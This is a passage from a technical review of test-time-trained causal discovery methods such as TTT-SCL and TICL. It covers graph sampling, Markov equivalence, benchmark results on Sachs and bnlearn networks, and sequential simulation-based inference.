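Here π is the probability of a graph given the data, and Q is the probability of proposing one graph from another. If proposals are equally likely in both directions, Q cancels. What remains is the ratio of two probabilities, the form in *Improved learning of Bayesian networks* (2013). Probabilities are never negative, so the ratio behaves properly. A score based on log-likelihood is on a logarithmic scale, where the corresponding rule uses the difference between scores:

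α = min(1, exp[score(new) − score(current)]).

A rise from −400 to −390 now always passes. A fall from −400 to −401 passes 37% of the time, and a fall from −400 to −410 passes about once in 22,000 attempts.

Graph searches often need the Q terms. The sampler in *Scalable Bayesian structure learning of directed acyclic graphs via Laplace approximation* (2026) picks a pair of variables and always proposes adding an arrow if there is none. If there is one, it proposes deleting or reversing it with equal probability. The Q terms halve the acceptance ratio for insertions and double it for deletions, which prevents the sampler from keeping too many arrows.

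Even with the right rule, the last 200 graphs from one walk are far from independent, because successive graphs differ by at most one arrow and the program saves the same graph again after a rejected proposal. *Partition MCMC for inference on acyclic digraphs* (2015) notes that such walks can struggle to converge even for relatively small graphs. Deng and colleagues argue that the saved graphs cover a neighbourhood of plausible structures around the true one, but this holds only if the walk reaches that neighbourhood within 1,800 steps.

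### Three graphs with the same score

No search can settle a direction that the data leave open. Consider a chain in which X causes Y and Y causes Z:

X = ε_X, Y = X + ε_Y, Z = Y + ε_Z,

where each noise term is normal with variance 1. The equations come from Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Identifiable Structures Helps Avoid Bias in DNN-based Supervised Causal Learning*, the work that introduced SiCL. A program that fits linear equations to a very large table from this chain finds the following noise variances under five candidate graphs:

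| Graph | Noise variance of X | Of Y | Of Z | Product | Arrows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| X ← Y ← Z | 1/2 | 2/3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| X ← Y → Z | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| X → Y ← Z | 1 | 1/2 | 3 | 3/2 | 2 |
| X → Y → Z and X → Z | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

With normal noise, the average log-probability of a row is −½ ln[(2πe)³ × product], so the fit depends only on the product. The first three graphs fit equally well and have the same number of arrows, so they have the same score. The fourth graph's log-probability is lower by ½ ln(3/2), or about 0.2 per row, which adds up to 41 over 200 rows. The fifth fits as well as the first but is penalised for an unnecessary arrow.

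A perfect sampler would therefore visit the first three graphs equally often. The program fits each one to the same test table, so all three generate tables with the same distribution. The network is trained on one kind of table with three different labels, and can at best learn how often each arrow occurs. The arrow from X to Y, like the arrow from rainfall to soil moisture in the earlier example, is in one graph out of three and gets a probability of 1/3. The reverse arrow is in the other two and gets 2/3, as does the arrow from Y to Z. If the network keeps every arrow with a probability above one half, it outputs X ← Y → Z and gets the first arrow wrong.

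The developers' simulator determines these probabilities for a static network. In TTT-SCL, they depend on how often the search visited each graph in its last 200 steps. If 150 of those steps happened to be at X → Y → Z, the network would learn a probability of 3/4 for the arrow from X to Y, even though the evidence for that arrow had not changed.

Zhang and colleagues also point out that networks that predict each arrow separately can produce graphs that the data rule out. The arrows X → Y and Z → Y each have a probability of 1/3 here, so drawing them independently produces one such graph, X → Y ← Z, one time in nine. They prove that, for larger graphs with one central variable, even a perfectly trained network can produce impossible graphs about 26% of the time. SiCL avoids this by predicting links and v-structures, which the data can determine. TTT-SCL could use such a network in its last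 step.

The tie also depends on normal noise. If X and the noise in Y are uniform instead, a scatter plot of X and Y fills a parallelogram. If the program fits the wrong direction, the errors in predicting X have a narrow spread at extreme values of Y and a wide one in the middle. The program draws new errors without regard to Y, so the table it generates loses the parallelogram's shape. Tables generated from the correct direction keep that shape, so the network can learn to tell the two apart. An advantage of training on generated tables is that this can work even if the score is calculated assuming normal noise and doesn't reflect the difference.

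### Errors that fitting cannot repair

The fitted simulator has fixed assumptions of its own. It adds up the effects of a variable's causes, so it can't represent a fertiliser that works only when it rains. It also assumes there are no hidden causes and no measurement error.

In the earlier field example, rainfall affects plant height only through soil moisture, which is measured by a noisy probe. The noise makes rainfall appear to affect height directly. With 200 rows, adding a direct link between them to the true graph raises the total log-likelihood by about 7. Averaged over three variables, this gain is 2.3, which exceeds the penalty of 1, so the search favours the false link. More rows make this mistake more certain. The program then generates tables in which rainfall really does affect height directly, and the network learns to predict that link.

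TTT-SCL can thus correct a simulator whose curves or noise have the wrong shape, but it cannot detect that the table came from a process outside its family of models.

### Results by dataset

Deng and colleagues tested TTT-SCL on the same five kinds of data as the published AVICI network. The simulated tables had 10 variables, the SynTReN gene-network data had 20, and the Sachs protein data had 11. The AUROC scores below include those for the seed graph and, where reported, the highest-scoring graph in the search.

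| Test data | NOTEARS seed | Highest-scoring graph | TTT-SCL, NOTEARS seed | TTT-SCL, random seed | AVICI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random smooth curves, normal noise | 80.5 | 88.9 | 91.8 | 88.4 | 97.8 |
| Linear equations, uniform noise | 82.0 | 80.1 | 86.3 | 82.3 | 75.6 |
| Chebyshev polynomials, normal noise | 52.2 | 75.8 | 83.0 | 79.6 | 81.7 |
| SynTReN | 49.8 | – | 80.1 | 72.0 | 65.4 |
| Sachs | 61.8 | 66.6 | 78.9 | 58.6 | 62.3 |

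With a NOTEARS seed, TTT-SCL had the highest AUROC on four of the five. AVICI scored higher on smooth curves, which closely resemble its training data. TTT-SCL came within six points of AVICI there, even though it trained on only 200 tables and started without AVICI's broad training.

TTT-SCL's lead over AVICI on polynomials is 1.3 points, which is too small to mean much given standard deviations of 8.7 and 10.5. AVICI had higher accuracy (80.6% against 77.1%) and a larger area under the precision-recall curve (69.3 against 66.0), though TTT-SCL had the higher F1.

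On linear data, the choice of measure changes the winner. NOTEARS alone beat TTT-SCL on three of the four measures:

| Linear equations, uniform noise | NOTEARS | TTT-SCL, NOTEARS seed |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 82.0 | 86.3 |
| Accuracy | 89.1 | 78.7 |
| F1 | 76.6 | 65.4 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 69.7 | 65.0 |

The extra computation therefore made a good graph worse, and is useful only to someone who just wants a ranking of possible arrows. The search lowered the AUROC from 82.0 to 80.1, and the network then raised it to 86.3. The search may have done harm because the score assumed normal noise. Markov-equivalent linear graphs would then get equal scores, and the search would move away from directions that NOTEARS had got right.

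### Why NOTEARS does well on simulated linear data

NOTEARS may have had an unfair advantage on the linear tables. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) showed that variables in simulated data tend to have larger variances further down the causal order, because each one accumulates variation from its causes. Algorithms that minimise squared error, such as NOTEARS, can exploit this.

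Suppose B = 1.5A + noise, where A and the noise both have variance 1, so B has variance 3.25. If we treat A as the cause, the total squared error is the variance of A plus the variance in B that A doesn't explain, 1 + 1 = 2. If we treat B as the cause, it is 3.25 + 0.31 = 3.56, so the correct direction has the lower error. Recording A in millimetres instead of centimetres multiplies its variance by 100 without changing which variable is the cause. The two totals become 101 and 34, so the wrong direction now has the lower error.

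In linear simulations by Reisach and colleagues, the variable at the end of a causal path had a larger variance than the variable at its start in over 94% of cases on average. When they rescaled every variable to the same variance, NOTEARS no longer recovered the true graph or even its equivalence class. On Li and colleagues' synthetic benchmark, NOTEARS had an F1 of 0.28, the same as a control that puts the variables in random order and then runs regressions.

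If the linear tables in the TTT-SCL tests kept their original scales, this artefact may explain part of the NOTEARS seed's strength. Real measurements have no natural common scale, so users can't count on a seed of that quality.

### How much the network adds

The final network has a higher AUROC than the highest-scoring graph on all four datasets where both figures are available. Deng and colleagues attribute this improvement to learning, since a classical score-based method would stop at the highest-scoring graph.

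Part of the rise in AUROC occurs simply because the network gives each possible arrow a probability, while a graph only shows whether each arrow is present. AUROC measures how well a method ranks true arrows above absent ones, so a method with graded scores has an advantage. For a yes-or-no graph, AUROC is the average of the share of true arrows that the graph includes and the share of absent arrows that it leaves out.

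The reported accuracy and F1 scores let us calculate how many arrows each method got right on Sachs and SynTReN. The scores are consistent with reference graphs of 19 arrows for Sachs and 20 for SynTReN.

| Method | Sachs: correct | Sachs: false | SynTReN: correct | SynTReN: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 8 | 8 | 6 | 47 |
| NOTEARS | 6 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| AVICI | 3 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| TTT-SCL, random seed | 6 | 25 | 11 | 101 |
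| TTT-SCL, NOTEARS seed | 11 | 9 | 9 | 27 |

On Sachs, the yes-or-no version of TTT-SCL's output has an AUROC of (11/19 + 93/102)/2, or 74.5, compared with 78.9 for the graded version and 66.6 for the highest-scoring graph. About eight points of the network's 12-point lead over that graph therefore come from choosing better arrows, and about four from grading them. On SynTReN, the yes-or-no version scores 69 instead of 80.1. This is still better than every classical method, the best of which scored 64.6, but by a much smaller margin than in the published table.

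A fairer test of the network would compare it with the average of the 200 saved graphs. If 120 of them contain a particular arrow, that arrow gets a probability of 0.6. Researchers who sample graphs routinely average them like this, and averaging needs no network. Without that comparison, nobody can tell how much of the improvement comes from training on generated tables and how much from combining many graphs.

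### What the seed contributes

Deng and colleagues say that a good seed provides useful prior knowledge and speeds up the search. The SynTReN result suggests another explanation. NOTEARS returned a single incorrect arrow there, so the seed contained no correct causal information. Yet starting from it gave an AUROC of 80.1, compared with 72.0 from a random graph.

An almost empty graph may be a better place to start than a random one with many false arrows. On SynTReN, where the true graph has 20 arrows, the final network predicted 112 after starting from a random graph and 36 after starting from the NOTEARS seed. The pattern on Sachs is similar, with 31 arrows against 20. Starting the search from an empty graph would be an easy way to test this explanation.

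More search steps also improve the results from a poor seed. On Sachs, increasing the number of steps from 2,000 to 5,000 raised the AUROC of the random-seed version from 58.6 to 71.9. On smooth curves, the same increase raised it only from 88.4 to 89.1, compared with 91.8 for a NOTEARS seed. Deng and colleagues conclude that the seed affects efficiency but does not set a fundamental limit. The Sachs result supports this, but on smooth curves the extra steps closed only a fifth of the gap between the random and NOTEARS seeds.

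The AUROC of 58.6, which came from a failed search, is also lower than that of every other method on Sachs, including the frozen AVICI network. TTT-SCL involves random draws at every stage, but the Sachs results include no measure of how much they vary from run to run.

### Too many arrows

Removing the penalty for arrows reduced AUROC on all five datasets. It fell from 78.9 to 63.5 on Sachs, from 83.0 to 69.7 on polynomials and from 91.8 to 86.8 on smooth curves. The drops were smaller on SynTReN, from 80.1 to 76.1, and on linear data, from 86.3 to 84.3. Without the penalty, the saved graphs for the simulated data had nearly 39 arrows on average, out of the 45 possible with ten variables.

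Deng and colleagues then ran a test in which they built training graphs by adding more and more false arrows to the known true graph. They refitted the equations each time and trained networks on the results. Each total score in the fourth column is their figure for the fit plus the penalty for arrows.

| False arrows added | Average number of arrows | Fit (AD) | Score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
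| Few or none | 25.9 | −375 | −400.9 | 100 |
| More | 32.3 | −368 | −400.3 | 97.2 |
| Most | 36.6 | −362 | −398.6 | 90.8 |

The AUROC column is encouraging. If the training graphs are close to the truth, a network trained on tables generated from them can recover the true graph perfectly, and it tolerates a fair number of false arrows in those graphs.

The score is highest for the graphs with the most false arrows, and those graphs produced the worst network. This is a problem for the method, because a search that maximised the score would move away from the true graph in this experiment. The penalty of one point per arrow is too low here, because ten extra arrows improved the fit by 13.

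The score also predicts performance less reliably than Deng and colleagues claim. On polynomials, the version with a random seed had the highest average score but not the highest AUROC. On smooth curves, the version without a penalty for arrows had a higher score than the random-seed version (−397.0 against −403.3) but a lower AUROC (86.8 against 88.4).

### Limited evidence from real data

On Sachs, the only real dataset in these tests, TTT-SCL found three more correct arrows and one more false arrow than PC. This is the best result of any method in the comparison, but it is based on very few arrows and on a reference graph that researchers dispute.

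*Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (2026) notes that the biology may contain feedback loops, and removes one arrow from the reference graph to eliminate a loop. According to *Selecting valid adjustment sets with uncertain causal graphs* (2025), the main disagreement is whether three of the molecules, Plcg, PIP2 and PIP3, are linked to the rest. *Linear Causal Discovery with Interventional Constraints* (2025) uses a version with 20 arrows, and lists possible hidden causes and mismatches between the accepted graph and the measurements. Using a different version of the graph could easily change a lead of three arrows.

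Four further tests used the expert-drawn graphs Asia, Cancer, Earthquake and Survey from bnlearn, a public collection. TTT-SCL had the highest AUROC on all four, between 91.0 and 98.8, while AVICI scored between 83.3 and 94.0. The graphs represent real subjects such as medical diagnosis, but Deng and colleagues generated the data with Chebyshev polynomials, and there is no reason to think that real relationships, such as the effect of smoking on lung cancer, follow these polynomials. The tests show that the method works on realistic patterns of arrows when the equations are smooth curves with added noise, as its fitting step assumes.

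AVICI is also no longer a strong baseline. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, which did not include TTT-SCL, AVICI had an F1 of 0.32 on synthetic data, about half that of FoundCause. TTT-SCL's F1 of 0.56 on Sachs is higher than the 0.42 that Chen and colleagues report for DAG-FM, but TTT-SCL used only the 853 measurements of undisturbed cells, while DAG-FM used all 7,466, most of them from cells that the experimenters had treated. A direct comparison with the 2026 foundation models would show whether fitting a simulator to each table still works better than training once on data from a very broad simulator.

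### Guarantees for the score and for the network

Deng and colleagues observe that classical score-based search is a special case of TTT-SCL. If the last step uses a rule that returns the saved graph with the highest score instead of the network, TTT-SCL gives the same answer as the classical method. They infer that the score's guarantees also apply to TTT-SCL, and that the trained network is at least as reliable as the highest-scoring graph.

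The observation is correct, but the inference doesn't follow, because a guarantee for that special rule doesn't cover a neural network. Suppose the highest-scoring graph is the true one and lacks a certain arrow, while 150 of the 200 saved graphs contain it with a fitted effect too weak to notice in 200 rows. The generated tables then look the same with and without the arrow, so the network learns to give the arrow a probability of 0.75 and wrongly includes it.

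Proofs of the score's guarantees typically require the penalty per arrow to grow with the number of rows, but more slowly than the total log-likelihood, so that it is large enough to exclude false arrows and small enough to keep weak true ones. TTT-SCL's penalty stays at one point per arrow regardless of the number of rows. The proofs also assume that the search finds the best graph, which 2,000 random steps can't guarantee.

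Guarantees for trained networks do exist, but they need different assumptions. Chen and colleagues prove that DAG-FM settles on the true graph as the number of rows grows, assuming perfect training, no hidden causes and a simulator in which no two graphs can produce the same distribution of data. TTT-SCL's simulator also leaves out hidden causes, but different graphs in it can produce the same distribution. For example, the search may visit all three versions of the chain from X to Z, and the network then trains on all of them.

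### Running time

A prediction for one table with 10 variables takes about 31 minutes, of which the search takes 26. With 30 variables, it takes 127 minutes:

| Step | 10 variables | 20 variables | 30 variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for graphs | 26 min | 61 min | 113 min |
| Fitting equations and generating tables | 1.3 min | 3.2 min | 5.6 min |
| Training the network | 3.3 min | 5.8 min | 8.3 min |

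Li and colleagues found that AVICI takes about 0.03 seconds on a table with 10 variables, after about a minute to load the network. TTT-SCL is therefore tens of thousands of times slower per table. Deng and colleagues argue that scientists who study proteins or heart disease care more about a reliable answer than about an hour of computing. This is reasonable for a single important dataset, but TTT-SCL is too slow for uses that involve thousands of tables.

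Much of the search time looks avoidable. The program's running-time estimate assumes that it refits the equations of all variables for every proposed graph. But adding or deleting an arrow changes the causes of only one variable, and reversing an arrow changes the causes of two. The other terms in the score stay the same, so the program could store and reuse them. With 10 variables, this would cut the fitting work to a fifth or less.

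The time saved could go toward a longer search, which larger graphs will need. With 2,000 proposals, a graph of ten variables gets about 44 attempts for each of its 45 pairs, while a graph of thirty variables gets fewer than five for each of its 435 pairs.

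## Causal discovery when the interventions are unknown

Experiments can often show which of two variables causes the other when ordinary measurements can't. Many scientific datasets combine ordinary measurements with measurements taken after an intervention. Chen and colleagues built TICL (Test-time Interventional Causal Learning) for such data, including cases where nobody knows exactly which variables were changed.

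### How an experiment rules out graphs

An intervention changes how one or more variables, called its targets, get their values. A hard intervention removes a target's dependence on its usual causes, while a soft intervention changes that dependence but may not remove it entirely. In the field example, a sheet that keeps out half the rain is a soft intervention on soil moisture, and a full rain cover with sprinklers that set the moisture at random is a hard one.

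Three graphs fitted the original field data equally well. The hard intervention on moisture separates them, because each predicts a different pattern in the new measurements:

| Graph | Rainfall and moisture | Moisture and height |
|---|---|---|
| Rainfall → moisture → height | Unrelated | Related |
| Height → moisture → rainfall | Related | Unrelated |
| Rainfall ← moisture → height | Related | Related |

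This works if we know that the sprinklers acted on moisture, but an intervention's targets are often uncertain. Gene editing can alter unintended genes, and chemicals can act on more than their intended target (Xu, Taeb and colleagues, 2026, *Mixed-Integer Programming for Causal Discovery with Unknown Hard-Intervention Targets*).

Suppose the sprinklers happened to reproduce the natural average and spread of soil moisture, and a researcher knows only that the second table came from some experiment. In this table, rainfall is unrelated to the other two variables, and moisture and height keep their usual correlation of 0.5. An intervention on moisture in the true graph would produce this pattern, but so would an intervention on rainfall in the reversed graph, so the researcher can no longer use the experiment to tell the two graphs apart.

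If the sprinklers instead raise the average moisture from 0 to 1, the true graph gives the simplest explanation. Rainfall has the same distribution as before and plants respond to moisture as before, so only the process behind moisture has changed. If moisture caused both rainfall and height, the experiment would have had to change both moisture and how rainfall responds to it. In the reversed graph, all three processes would have had to change.

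Xu and colleagues turn this preference for few changes into a score. For linear equations with normal noise and hard interventions, they search for the graph and the targets that minimise

misfit + λ_g × (number of arrows) + λ_δ × (number of targets),

where λ_g and λ_δ set the two penalties. Their program proved that it had found the best possible score in 126 of 180 fits to synthetic data. Unknown targets therefore don't by themselves require a trained model.

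### Pooling the experiments

TICL handles unknown targets with joint causal inference, a framework described in *Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* (Mooij, Magliacane and Claassen, 2016). The method combines the data from all the experiments into one table and adds indicator variables that record which experiment each row came from. It then treats the indicators as extra variables in the causal graph. An arrow from an indicator to soil moisture, for example, means that the experiment acted directly on soil moisture, so learning the graph also identifies the targets.

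Let C be 0 for rows from the natural field and 1 for rows from the irrigated one, where sprinklers raise the average moisture. In the pooled table, C is unrelated to rainfall but related to both moisture and height. Among rows with the same moisture, C is unrelated to height, so its only link is to moisture. Rainfall and C are independent and both have links to moisture, so their arrows must meet there in a v-structure. Height and C don't form a v-structure at moisture, so the remaining arrow must run from moisture to height. This identifies the intervention's target and the whole graph without using any prior knowledge of what the sprinklers did.

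This reasoning assumes that no measured variable influences the choice of experiment. Mooij and colleagues consider this easy to justify when the experimenter chooses the intervention before measuring anything, but not when a doctor chooses a treatment after examining the patient. If a farmer irrigates only in dry weeks, rainfall influences C. A method that forbids arrows into C can explain the association between the two only by an arrow from C to rainfall, so it would wrongly conclude that irrigation affects rainfall.

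TICL also assumes that no hidden factor affects both the choice of experiment and the measured variables. Random assignment guarantees this, but other designs may not. Another difficulty is that causes can change direction between experiments. Mooij and colleagues give the example of a car, where the engine drives the wheels when going uphill and the wheels drive the engine when going downhill. A single graph for both situations contains a loop, which their framework allows but TICL's graphs can't contain.

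### Sampling graphs near the test data

TICL's forerunner is the work of Ma, Ding and colleagues, in *ML4S* (2022), who took their training tables from "vicinal graphs", whose data have a similar joint distribution to the test table. TICL extends this from links to the directions of arrows and to interventions, and replaces their rule of thumb for choosing graphs with sampling. It works as follows:

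1. BLIP, a classical search algorithm, finds a seed graph for the pooled table.
2. The program estimates a probability table for each variable, which gives the probability of each of its values for every combination of its causes' values.
3. It proposes a small change to the arrows. It excludes changes that break the rules for indicators, such as an arrow from a measured variable to an indicator.
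4. It accepts or rejects the new graph at random, with a probability that depends on how well each graph explains the test data.
5. It updates the probability tables and generates new rows from them.
6. After collecting many pairs of graph and data, it trains one classifier to predict links and another to predict v-structures.
7. The two classifiers predict the graph of the original pooled table.

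The fourth step uses the standard Metropolis–Hastings rule, so a long enough run visits graphs in proportion to their probability given the test data (their posterior probability). TTT-SCL's printed rule does not guarantee this. TICL also runs many searches in parallel instead of one.

Updating the probability tables saves work because a variable whose causes haven't changed keeps its old table. When a variable loses a cause, the program averages over that cause. For example, suppose the soil is wet with probability 0.9 after rain and 0.3 otherwise, and it rains on a third of days. Without the arrow from rain, the probability of wet soil is 0.9 × 1/3 + 0.3 × 2/3 = 0.5. The formula Chen and colleagues print leaves out the weights and would give 1.2, which can't be a probability, so the program presumably includes the weights.

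When a variable gains a cause, the program draws the new probabilities at random from a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over sets of probabilities. It fits this distribution by maximum likelihood and then widens it. The effect of an added arrow is therefore partly random, whereas TTT-SCL fits every effect to the test table. The randomness moves the generated data further from the test data, but it may make the labels more useful, because a false arrow with a random effect is more likely to be visible in the generated table than one with a fitted effect close to zero.

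### Replacing PC's rule with a trained classifier

TICL's classifiers follow the structure of the PC algorithm. PC records a separating set for each link it removes, which contains the variables that made the pair independent. It then checks each trio a – c – b in which a and b both have links to c but not to each other. If c is outside the separating set of a and b, PC marks the trio as a v-structure, a → c ← b.

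As Dai, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *ML4C*, point out, this is a classifier with one feature and a fixed rule:

F = 1 if c is in the separating set, and 0 otherwise; predict a v-structure if F = 0.

A variant called Majority-PC finds all the separating sets and uses the share that contain c:

F = (separating sets that contain c) / (all separating sets); predict a v-structure if F ≤ 0.5.

With perfect independence tests, the share of separating sets that contain c is always 0 or 1, so PC and Majority-PC agree. With limited data, some tests are wrong. If c appears in two of five separating sets, Majority-PC predicts a v-structure, while PC's prediction depends on which set it found.

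Dai and colleagues replaced the fixed rule with ML4C, a classifier trained on synthetic data. Given the links between the variables, ML4C scored an F1 above 0.9 on networks of more than 1,000 variables, where the best competing method scored about 0.6. ML4C didn't train on data derived from the test table, so a learned rule can do well even without test-time training.

TICL uses XGBoost, a program that combines many small decision trees. For each trio, the v-structure classifier starts from 24 types of dependence measurement among a, b and their neighbours, with different variables held fixed. It also receives 12 numbers describing the sizes and overlaps of the neighbouring and separating sets. The link classifier works in stages, as in ML4S, and holds more variables fixed at each stage. Finally, logical rules fill in any other directions that follow from the v-structures, such as the arrow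 from moisture to height above.

TICL's classifiers, like Zhang and colleagues' network SiCL, never have to predict a direction that the data can't determine. Dai and colleagues show that a classifier trained to predict such directions can do no better than chance. TICL's classifiers get the same labels from all three equivalent versions of the chain from X to Z, however often the search visits each one, whereas TTT-SCL's network got contradictory labels from them.

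Chen and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited data and perfect independence tests, TICL's features contain enough information to reproduce PC's correct answer. A flexible enough classifier can represent the required rule, but the proof doesn't show that training on a few hundred sampled graphs will find it.

### Results on 14 networks

Chen and colleagues tested TICL on 14 networks from bnlearn, with 5 to 109 discrete variables each. They generated 10,000 rows from each undisturbed network and another 10,000 for each experiment, in which they replaced one variable's probability table with a random one. They ran one experiment for every five variables. By default, TICL trained on 400 graphs with 10,000 rows each.

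The table shows F1 scores for the arrows whose directions the data can determine and for the intervention targets. "Best other" is the highest score among eight more methods, three of which were given the targets.

| Network | Variables | Graph: TICL | Graph: BLIP | Graph: best other | Targets: TICL | Targets: BLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
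| Survey | 6 | 1.00 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Asia | 8 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Sachs | 11 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Child | 20 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.57 |
| Insurance | 27 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Water | 32 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Mildew | 35 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.35 |
| Alarm | 37 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.38 |
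| Barley | 48 | 0.63 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.34 |
| Hailfinder | 56 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.34 |
| Hepar2 | 70 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Win95pts | 76 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| Pathfinder | 109 | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.74 | 0.23 |

TICL's average rank was 1.36 for graphs and 1.00 for targets, so no method beat it at finding targets on any network. The ranks somewhat overstate its lead for graphs, because several competitors crashed or ran out of time on the larger networks. AVICI, the pretrained model, also did badly on Sachs, with an F1 of 0.22, but it was trained mainly on continuous data rather than categorical data.

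The comparison with BLIP is more informative because TICL starts from BLIP's graph for the pooled table. TICL raised the average F1 for graphs from 0.68 to 0.75 and for targets from 0.55 to 0.84. The additional sampling and training thus helped much more with the targets than with the rest of the graph. But none of the competing methods averaged the sampled graphs directly, so it is unclear how much of either gain required a trained classifier.

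Chen and colleagues report that TICL takes about as long as the classical methods, which finished within 50 seconds, while other learning-based methods typically took 100 to 500 seconds. TTT-SCL needs about half an hour for ten variables.

### Random graphs, random seeds and good seeds

To test whether the training data need to resemble the test data, Chen and colleagues kept the classifiers the same and changed only how they generated the training graphs. One version used purely random graphs with 10 to 50 variables. The other two used a search, which started from a random graph in one version and from a good seed in the standard version. Both searches beat random graphs on every measure, and the good seed gave the best results.

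This is the clearest evidence that test-time training itself helps TICL, because the features and the type of classifier stay the same. It doesn't show which kind of similarity matters, because the searched graphs resemble the test case in number of variables, pattern of arrows and probabilities, while the random graphs may differ in all three.

The advantage of a good seed also shows that the searches stopped too early to sample from the posterior. Both versions have the same target posterior, so the starting graph would make no difference after a long enough search. The training graphs are therefore partly a sample of likely explanations and partly slightly altered copies of the seed. If BLIP makes a mistake that takes many changes to undo, most of the training graphs may share it.

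Performance also improved as the number of training graphs rose from 100 to 1,600, and larger networks gained more. Increasing the rows generated per graph from 1,000 to 20,000 helped too, because it made the independence tests more stable. On the Child network, Chen and colleagues varied the number of experiments from none to 80% of the number of variables. All seven methods improved with more experiments, as expected if interventions rule out graphs.

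### Where TICL loses

On Barley, Hailfinder and Pathfinder, TICL's graph had a lower F1 than the BLIP graph it started from. The loss is substantial on Barley, where TICL's graph needs 55 corrections and BLIP's needs 39, but on Hailfinder TICL's needs 42 and BLIP's 43. ENCO, which was given the intervention targets, did best on Pathfinder, and Chen and colleagues attribute its result to that information. That can't explain BLIP's small lead over TICL there, since neither of those methods was given the targets.

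Large probability tables alone don't explain the losses on Barley and Pathfinder. Their tables have about 114,000 and 72,000 parameters, so many combinations of values rarely or never occur in the data. But Mildew has 540,000 parameters, and TICL made its largest improvement over BLIP there.

When each experiment changed between one and three variables, TICL fell behind on the three smallest networks. Its F1 on Earthquake was 0.60, while BLIP and two other methods found the graph perfectly. Earthquake has just four arrows, so a few mistakes change the F1 a lot. TICL scored 0.83 on Survey and 0.86 on Asia, compared with 0.91 and 0.95 for BLIP. It was still ahead on the four larger networks tested, though by only 0.01 on Child and 0.02 on Water.

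The Sachs network shows how much TICL's lead depends on the type and amount of data:

| Setting for Sachs | TICL | BLIP | Best other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft interventions on one variable | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Hard interventions on one variable | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Soft interventions on one to three variables | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 rows per experiment instead of 10,000 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.67 |
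| 2,000 undisturbed rows instead of 10,000 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.65 |

With fewer undisturbed rows, TICL scored more than twice as high as BLIP but well below IGSP, which is given the intervention targets. JCI-PC, which applies PC to the pooled table without the targets, also beat TICL, scoring 0.63. TICL had more rows in total here (22,000) than in the test with smaller experiments (12,000), so the overall amount of data can't explain the drop. One network with 17 arrows is too little evidence to tell whether undisturbed rows are especially important or this result was bad luck.

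Hard interventions also removed most of TICL's advantage in finding the graph. Across the seven networks in that test, its F1 equalled BLIP's on three and was only 0.01 higher on two more. TICL still identified every target correctly on all seven.

### Test data from known networks

Chen and colleagues generated the Sachs data in these tests from the network's graph and probability tables, as they did for all 14 networks. The network is named after the protein experiment, but these data are not the real protein measurements used to test TTT-SCL. Researchers often test causal discovery on generated data because the true graph is rarely available for real data.

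Generated test data give TICL an advantage it wouldn't have in a laboratory. Like the test networks, TICL's simulator consists of a graph and probability tables, with no hidden causes or measurement error, so it can in principle reproduce every test network exactly. The experiments show that TICL can adapt to a simulator with unfamiliar settings, but not whether it can adapt when reality contains something its simulator leaves out.

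Experimental data make some of these omissions particularly harmful. Suppose nobody irrigates the field, but a new moisture probe in the second season gives higher readings. The season indicator is then related to measured moisture but not to rainfall or plant height. Under PC's rule, the indicator and plant height must both point to moisture. The resulting graph would show soil moisture as an intervention target and imply that taller plants make soil wetter. Training on data generated from that graph would reinforce the mistake.

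Other work on unknown targets has included real measurements. Mooij and colleagues tested joint causal inference on protein data from individual cells, and Xu and colleagues included an exploratory test on a controlled physical system. *SCOUT* (2026) presents a method that allows feedback loops and soft interventions with unknown targets, and reports better predictions than earlier methods on Perturb-CITE-seq, a dataset from cells with altered genes. Testing predictions avoids the need for a reference graph, and a similar test of TICL could use experiments withheld from the program. For most laboratory measurements, however, someone would first have to divide the values into categories or extend TICL to continuous data, which Chen and colleagues leave to future work.

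## Fitting scientific simulators to one observation

In epidemiology, neuroscience or economics, a simulator often already specifies which variables influence which, and the unknowns are numerical parameters θ, such as how fast a disease spreads. A researcher can easily choose θ and run the simulator to get data x, but inferring θ from x is hard because the likelihood p(x | θ) sums the probabilities of every chain of random events in the program that could have produced x.

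Simulation-based inference trains a network to do this backward step. The network's output is a posterior, a distribution that shows which parameter values are plausible given the data:

p(θ | x) ∝ p(x | θ) p(θ),

where the prior p(θ) describes what researchers believe before seeing the data. In the version called neural posterior estimation, a program draws θ from the prior, simulates x, and trains a network q to give a high probability q(θ | x) to the θ that produced each x. AVICI's training objective is the same, with a graph in place of the parameters.

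### One network for all observations or for one

An amortised network, trained on draws from the whole prior, can handle any observation the simulator might produce, but most of its training data look nothing like the one a researcher actually has. Sequential neural posterior estimation concentrates on that one, x_o:

1. Draw parameters from the prior, simulate data and train the network.
2. Give the network x_o, which yields a first estimate of the posterior.
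3. Draw new parameters from this estimate and simulate again.
4. Continue training on the new pairs, with a correction for where they came from.
5. Return to the second step until the estimate settles.

Papamakarios and Murray (2016) introduced this procedure in *Fast ε-free Inference of Simulation Models with Bayesian Conditional Density Estimation*. In a test with one unknown parameter, they trained an amortised network on 10,000 simulations and a sequential one on 1,800. Both learned the posterior at x_o well, but the sequential network was accurate only for data close to x_o.

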